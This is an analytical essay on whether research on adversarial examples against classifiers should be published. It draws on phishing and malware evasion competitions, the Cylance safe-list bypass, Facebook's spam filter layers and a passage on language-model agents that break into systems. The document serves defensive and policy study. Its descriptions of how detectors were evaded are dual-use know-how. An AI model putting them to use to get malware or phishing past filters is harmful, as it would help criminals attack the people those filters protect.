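Apruzzese and colleagues studied this with data from a 2021 competition. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code so that the pages looked the same but seven detectors missed them. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked those teams by how many queries they had used.

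| Rank | Queries | Day of last submission | Known about the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 | Two experts, who changed the page code in sophisticated ways |
| 2 | 343 | 41 | Nothing about its method |
| 3 | 608 | 12 | One person |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated most of the work |

The winners' attack needed just over half as many queries as the third-placed contestant's, but that contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners needed eight times as much working time, though two people working for 42 days is only seven times as much as one person working for 12. The true difference may be much smaller, because nobody recorded the hours and the winners didn't make their first submission until day 31.

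The winners had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries but probably less human effort. They changed their minds when they saw how few queries the leading team had used. A criminal would have no such reason to limit queries unless they were expensive or likely to reveal the attack.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that finding the adversarial perturbation "is not the expensive part". The expensive part, he wrote, is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace. A study of dataset features would help an attacker find the perturbation but not build the tool. The second premise therefore holds for queries, but queries may be only a small part of the resources an attacker needs.

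### What holds real attackers back

Criminals face systems more complicated than a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first three try to block, in turn, automated scripts, fake or stolen accounts, and accounts that behave unlike ordinary users. Only the fourth relies on the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally cannot tell which layer was responsible, and so learns little about how to alter an image to get it through.

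Facebook's four layers of defense weaken the case for restraint in publishing, since knowing a classifier's features does not get an attacker past the other three layers. But they also give attackers a reason to want efficient methods, because the first layer stops attackers who send many queries in a short time and might not detect an attack that needs only 20.

The phishing pages in NIST's example show what attackers do in practice. They came from 9,174 pages that the commercial detector was unsure about in July 2022, all imitating the 40 most targeted websites. Apruzzese and colleagues picked out 100 of these pages as possible adversarial examples. Of the 100, 25 had a restyled company name, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had a cropped image. On 16, the attackers had left out the company's name.

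Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably had not used gradients, but they could not rule it out, because they could not tell from an altered image how someone had made it. The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would not have included the most successful attacks, in which a page made the detector confidently give the wrong answer.

Other evidence suggests the same but has similar gaps. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" found two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. Attackers who succeed have no reason to report their attacks, and victims may not notice them. In a 2020 malware competition, the winning defence stopped 77 per cent of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers got all their samples past every detector, including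 that one, by hiding the malware inside another program.

Berlin asked why Sophos should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its detectors. He also expected Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that he was thinking of mass attacks, whereas researchers often imagine an attacker who chooses a few targets carefully. Evidence about spam and phishing is of little use for understanding that kind of attacker.

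### When a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real applications have no immediate need for a model that resists adversarial examples. If this is right, more efficient attacks threaten fewer systems than the research literature suggests.

They compare a normal model of accuracy $A$ with a robust model whose accuracy on ordinary inputs is lower by $z$. A fraction $p$ of all inputs are adversarial. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that attacks do not make the robust model any less accurate than it already is. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models do equally well when

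$$c_a \, p \, (A - z) = c_n \, (1 - p) \, z.$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm it adds through extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. (Raff and colleagues' printed general formula omits a factor of $z$, but this version follows from their starting equation.) If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes $pA = z$. If normal accuracy is 95 per cent and 1 per cent of inputs are adversarial, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

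Adversarial training usually costs far more accuracy than that, and it doesn't stop every attack. If $R$ is the share of adversarial inputs that the robust model still classifies correctly, $R$ replaces $A - z$ in the formula. The accuracies that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured then give these break-even points:

| | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after normal training | 93.03% | 76.15% |
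| Accuracy after adversarial training | 82.90% | 57.90% |
| Accuracy under attack after adversarial training | 54.86% | 35.16% |
| Share of inputs that must be adversarial, if all errors cost the same | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Share of inputs that must be adversarial, if an attacker's success costs 100 times as much | 0.18% | 0.52% |

When all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training would be worthwhile only for a system under constant attack. But it is worthwhile even if only a few inputs in a thousand are adversarial when an attack does much more damage than an ordinary mistake. In an example from Raff and colleagues, an honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster may move it abroad. The recommendation against robust models therefore depends heavily on how much damage a successful attack would do.

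Raff and colleagues also count the computation used in training, which they say can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher for a robust model. That estimate looks too high for the CIFAR-10 network in the table. Its adversarial training used seven attack steps per batch of images, so each update took about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

Their own article contains further objections to a general rule. They rate attacks that change a model's input as realistic when the attacker has partial or minimal knowledge of the system, which is when search efficiency matters most. They recommend that three groups prepare for such attacks: governments, companies that are high-reward targets, and suppliers whose models other companies build into products. They also say that their estimates of how often attacks occur are their own judgements.

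The formula is also limited as evidence about publication because it treats the attack rate $p$ as fixed, whereas the fear is that publication will raise it. Attackers may avoid adversarial examples because they have easier options. If so, a modest gain in efficiency will not change their behaviour. Raff and colleagues expect this to change for companies that improve only their ordinary security, because adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way to attack them. For now, the third premise is weak for mass phishing and spam, but more plausible for a well-defended target that is worth a great deal to an attacker.

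### When publication favours attack or defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out several factors that affect whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out other benefits of science, such as economic growth. The table applies their factors to an analysis of ImageNet's features.

| Factor | What it asks | An analysis of ImageNet's features |
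|---|---|---|
| Attackers' independent discovery | Could attackers find this out themselves? | Yes, if they can train and test a network |
| Sharing among attackers | Would the knowledge spread between them? | Easily, because "search the coarse patterns first" is a complete instruction |
| Attackers' receptiveness | Would attackers read and understand the paper? | Skilled ones could, but the phishing pages show no sign of it |
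| Sufficiency | Does the paper contain everything an attack needs? | No, the attacker must still build the search |
| Transferability | Can attackers use knowledge meant for defence, or the reverse? | Yes, both sides can use the same measurements |
| Defenders' prior knowledge | Did defenders already know of the problem? | They knew of adversarial examples, but not always of the weak frequencies |
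| Resources for a solution | How many more people will work on a defence? | Many researchers, but few companies |
| Available solutions | Does an effective defence exist? | Only a partial one |
| Spreading the solution | How hard is it to get the defence to everyone? | Hard, because each owner must retrain or replace a model |

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help attackers most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For ImageNet the zone looks narrow, because someone who can turn a chart of margins into a working attack can probably also produce the chart. The pictures, the networks and DeepFool are all public. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that in research generally, having an idea may be harder than carrying it out, but Guo and colleagues got this idea from the way JPEG compresses photographs, which is common knowledge among engineers.

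How much publication helps defenders depends largely on whether a remedy exists. Adversarial training offers some protection, and the 2020 analysis shows where it helps least. The training increased margins most at high frequencies, but on ImageNet those margins were already large. Developers who know this have reason to test adversarially trained networks with low-frequency perturbations as well.

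Stronger attacks also help defenders by exposing weak defences, as AutoAttack did with the defence by Bashivan and colleagues. Without such tests, a company might pay for protection it does not have. Attackers learn about the weakness too, but they can often find it by trying, whereas a defender who trusts the defence's published results has no reason to look for it.

Defenders benefit only if they act on the knowledge, and many companies are not ready to. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were prepared to assign staff to building robust models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about adversarial attacks, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference.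 This is weak evidence, since the researchers ran several tests on 12 volunteers. If the pattern is general, though, the people who train classifiers may be the least likely to act on a warning about these attacks.

The fourth premise does not clearly hold for ImageNet. Publication helps researchers who test defences more than it helps an attacker who could already look up low-frequency methods, but it does not help companies that ignore the research.

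### Why software may be a poor guide

People who favour open publication often cite experience with software. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Attackers are also likely to find many of these flaws themselves, so secrecy achieves less.

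These conditions do not always hold. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Unlike software, the locks could not be updated remotely, and many buildings needed new ones. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research will often resemble research on locks more than research on software, mainly because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit society cannot easily give up. Detecting AI-generated material may not solve this, because attackers can train their systems to avoid the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively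 conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

Their social argument applies less well to adversarial examples. In the telephone fraud, criminals used AI to deceive a person, whereas an adversarial example deceives an AI system, which its owner can retrain or replace. Their argument about remedies does apply. Adversarial training is only a partial remedy, and it does not reach every copy of a model automatically. Attackers can also learn to avoid detectors, as Liu and colleagues did with Blacklight.

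But the lack of a remedy does not by itself justify secrecy. The 2020 analysis explained a technique that attackers could already read about, whereas publishing the master-key method gave burglars a complete technique that few people outside the trade would have known.

### Whether silence would work

Withholding a result protects people only while attackers cannot get it elsewhere, and anyone can repeat the measurements on ImageNet with public tools.

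Researchers also tend to reach similar results at about the same time. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite three other groups that had described by 2020 how a network's robustness varies with frequency. They also mention another team that had independently built a dataset much like one of theirs, with a simple feature and a striped one, to study which features networks prefer. If one group had not published, another would probably have published something similar.

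The same argument came up over GPT-2, when two master's students in computer science rebuilt and released a version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that people should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Many people who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could not rebuild it. This reply has less force for an analysis of ImageNet, because an attacker without the skills to repeat the analysis would also struggle to turn the published version into an attack.

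Secrecy is also a poor long-term defence. A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues warned against defences that work only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that real attackers often have limited knowledge, so a defence against such attackers can still be useful. This is true of a company's private system, where the owner can control who learns what, but not of a public dataset.

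Researchers have already built language-model agents that break into computer systems, and an agent might also turn a published explanation into a working attack. This would widen what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, because people who lack the skill to apply a paper themselves could have an agent do it. Withholding code would also become less effective, since the agent could write the code from the paper's description.

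If agents could also run the analysis themselves, withholding the paper would achieve less too. An attacker could ask an agent to measure a network's margins without knowing that anyone had published such measurements. Publication would therefore be most dangerous if agents were good at applying published ideas but poor at finding new ones. In either case, agents would make little difference to low-frequency attacks, because restricting the search to coarse patterns is already simple to program. They would make more difference to methods that are hard to implement, such as learning a search space from another model. Defenders could use the same agents to test their classifiers.

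### Attackers who evade surveillance

The five premises treat the attacker as the person doing harm, but someone may have good reasons to fool a classifier. Shevlane and Dafoe count facial recognition that targets vulnerable people as a misuse of AI. By their reasoning, a protester who defeats such a system is defending against a misuse, even though the protester is the attacker in the terms of the technical literature. In that case, withholding the method would protect whoever runs the surveillance.

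Published attacks do not always help people who want to avoid being identified. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern that stops a facial recognition system from identifying anyone who wears it on a hat. They point out that it worked much less well on other recognition models and might attract attention. Someone who relied on it could end up in more danger. The system's operator can also read the paper describing the attack and retrain the model.

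An analysis of ImageNet is even less useful for protecting people in practice, because it concerns faint changes to a digital image, and a person in front of a camera cannot control the pixels. Still, nobody knows who would use the knowledge or against what, and that matters in deciding whether to publish it. Some systems built on ImageNet identify military targets, so a successful attack could prevent harm as well as cause it.

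### Legal risks to researchers

The law gives researchers little guidance. According to Raff and colleagues, current laws offer some recourse to victims of attacks on machine learning systems, but do not clearly settle who is liable or which procedures apply. Researchers who study public images on their own computers run little legal risk, since they do not touch anyone else's system. Those who test a commercial service may break its terms of use, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged about their DPAttack tests. Raff and colleagues add that people who copy a company's model by querying it may face legal consequences.

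Legal risk is a reason for researchers to be careful, but it does not show that publication would harm anyone else. It may also steer researchers away from real products and towards public datasets, so that they publish mostly about systems that few criminals attack. Few papers test real systems as it is, and Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies make such work easier through bug bounty programmes with clear rules for contact with researchers.

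### The same analysis of two datasets

Suppose one team identifies the features that classifiers learn from ImageNet. A second team runs the same analysis on the private training data of a malware filter that a company has installed on its customers' computers. The second team produces a list of text strings that make the filter more likely to treat a program as harmless.

Cylance's malware detector contained a list of features that marked programs as safe, to avoid false alarms. Cylance sold the product to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and study it. People outside the company extracted the list and added strings from it to malicious files, which the detector then accepted. Raff and colleagues consider this one of the few cases in which a robust model was among the only workable remedies.

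| Premise | ImageNet | The malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn something new | Hardly, since low-frequency attacks are public | Yes, unless they have already taken the product apart |
| Attacks become much cheaper | They need fewer queries, but still a search | An attacker could copy strings from the list with almost no search |
| Cost holds attackers back | Little evidence for this | Partly, though malware writers have other ways to avoid detection |
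| Defenders gain less than attackers | Unclear, as researchers gain more than most companies | Yes, if everyone sees the list, because the company could have received it privately |
| Withholding works | No, anyone can repeat the analysis | For a time, because the training data are private |

For ImageNet, most of the premises are false or unsupported, so the team should publish the analysis with its code. The team should also explain what the analysis adds to existing attacks, which a general warning about misuse leaves out.

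Publishing the list of strings, however, would give criminals a ready-made way to attack a product that people rely on, and the company is the only defender that can do much with the details. The team should report the list to the company and allow it time to retrain the filter. The team could then publish how it did the analysis and what kind of weakness it found, without the strings, so that other companies could check their own filters.

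Even for the filter, the case for secrecy has limits. Researchers described a similar attack on spam filters in 2005, in which the attacker adds words common in legitimate email, so the general idea is already public. The list would also become much less useful once the company retrained the filter on different data. If the company refused to act, its customers would need to know about the serious weakness so they could add other protection. The team could tell them without publishing the strings.

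Anyone can analyse a public malware dataset such as EMBER, so withholding an analysis would achieve little against a capable attacker. But the features that an analysis identifies may also influence commercial filters, and an outsider cannot tell how many filters are affected. Before publishing a ranked list of these features, researchers could ask a few security companies to test it against their products. If the list worked against one of them, the researchers would know which product was vulnerable and which company to notify.
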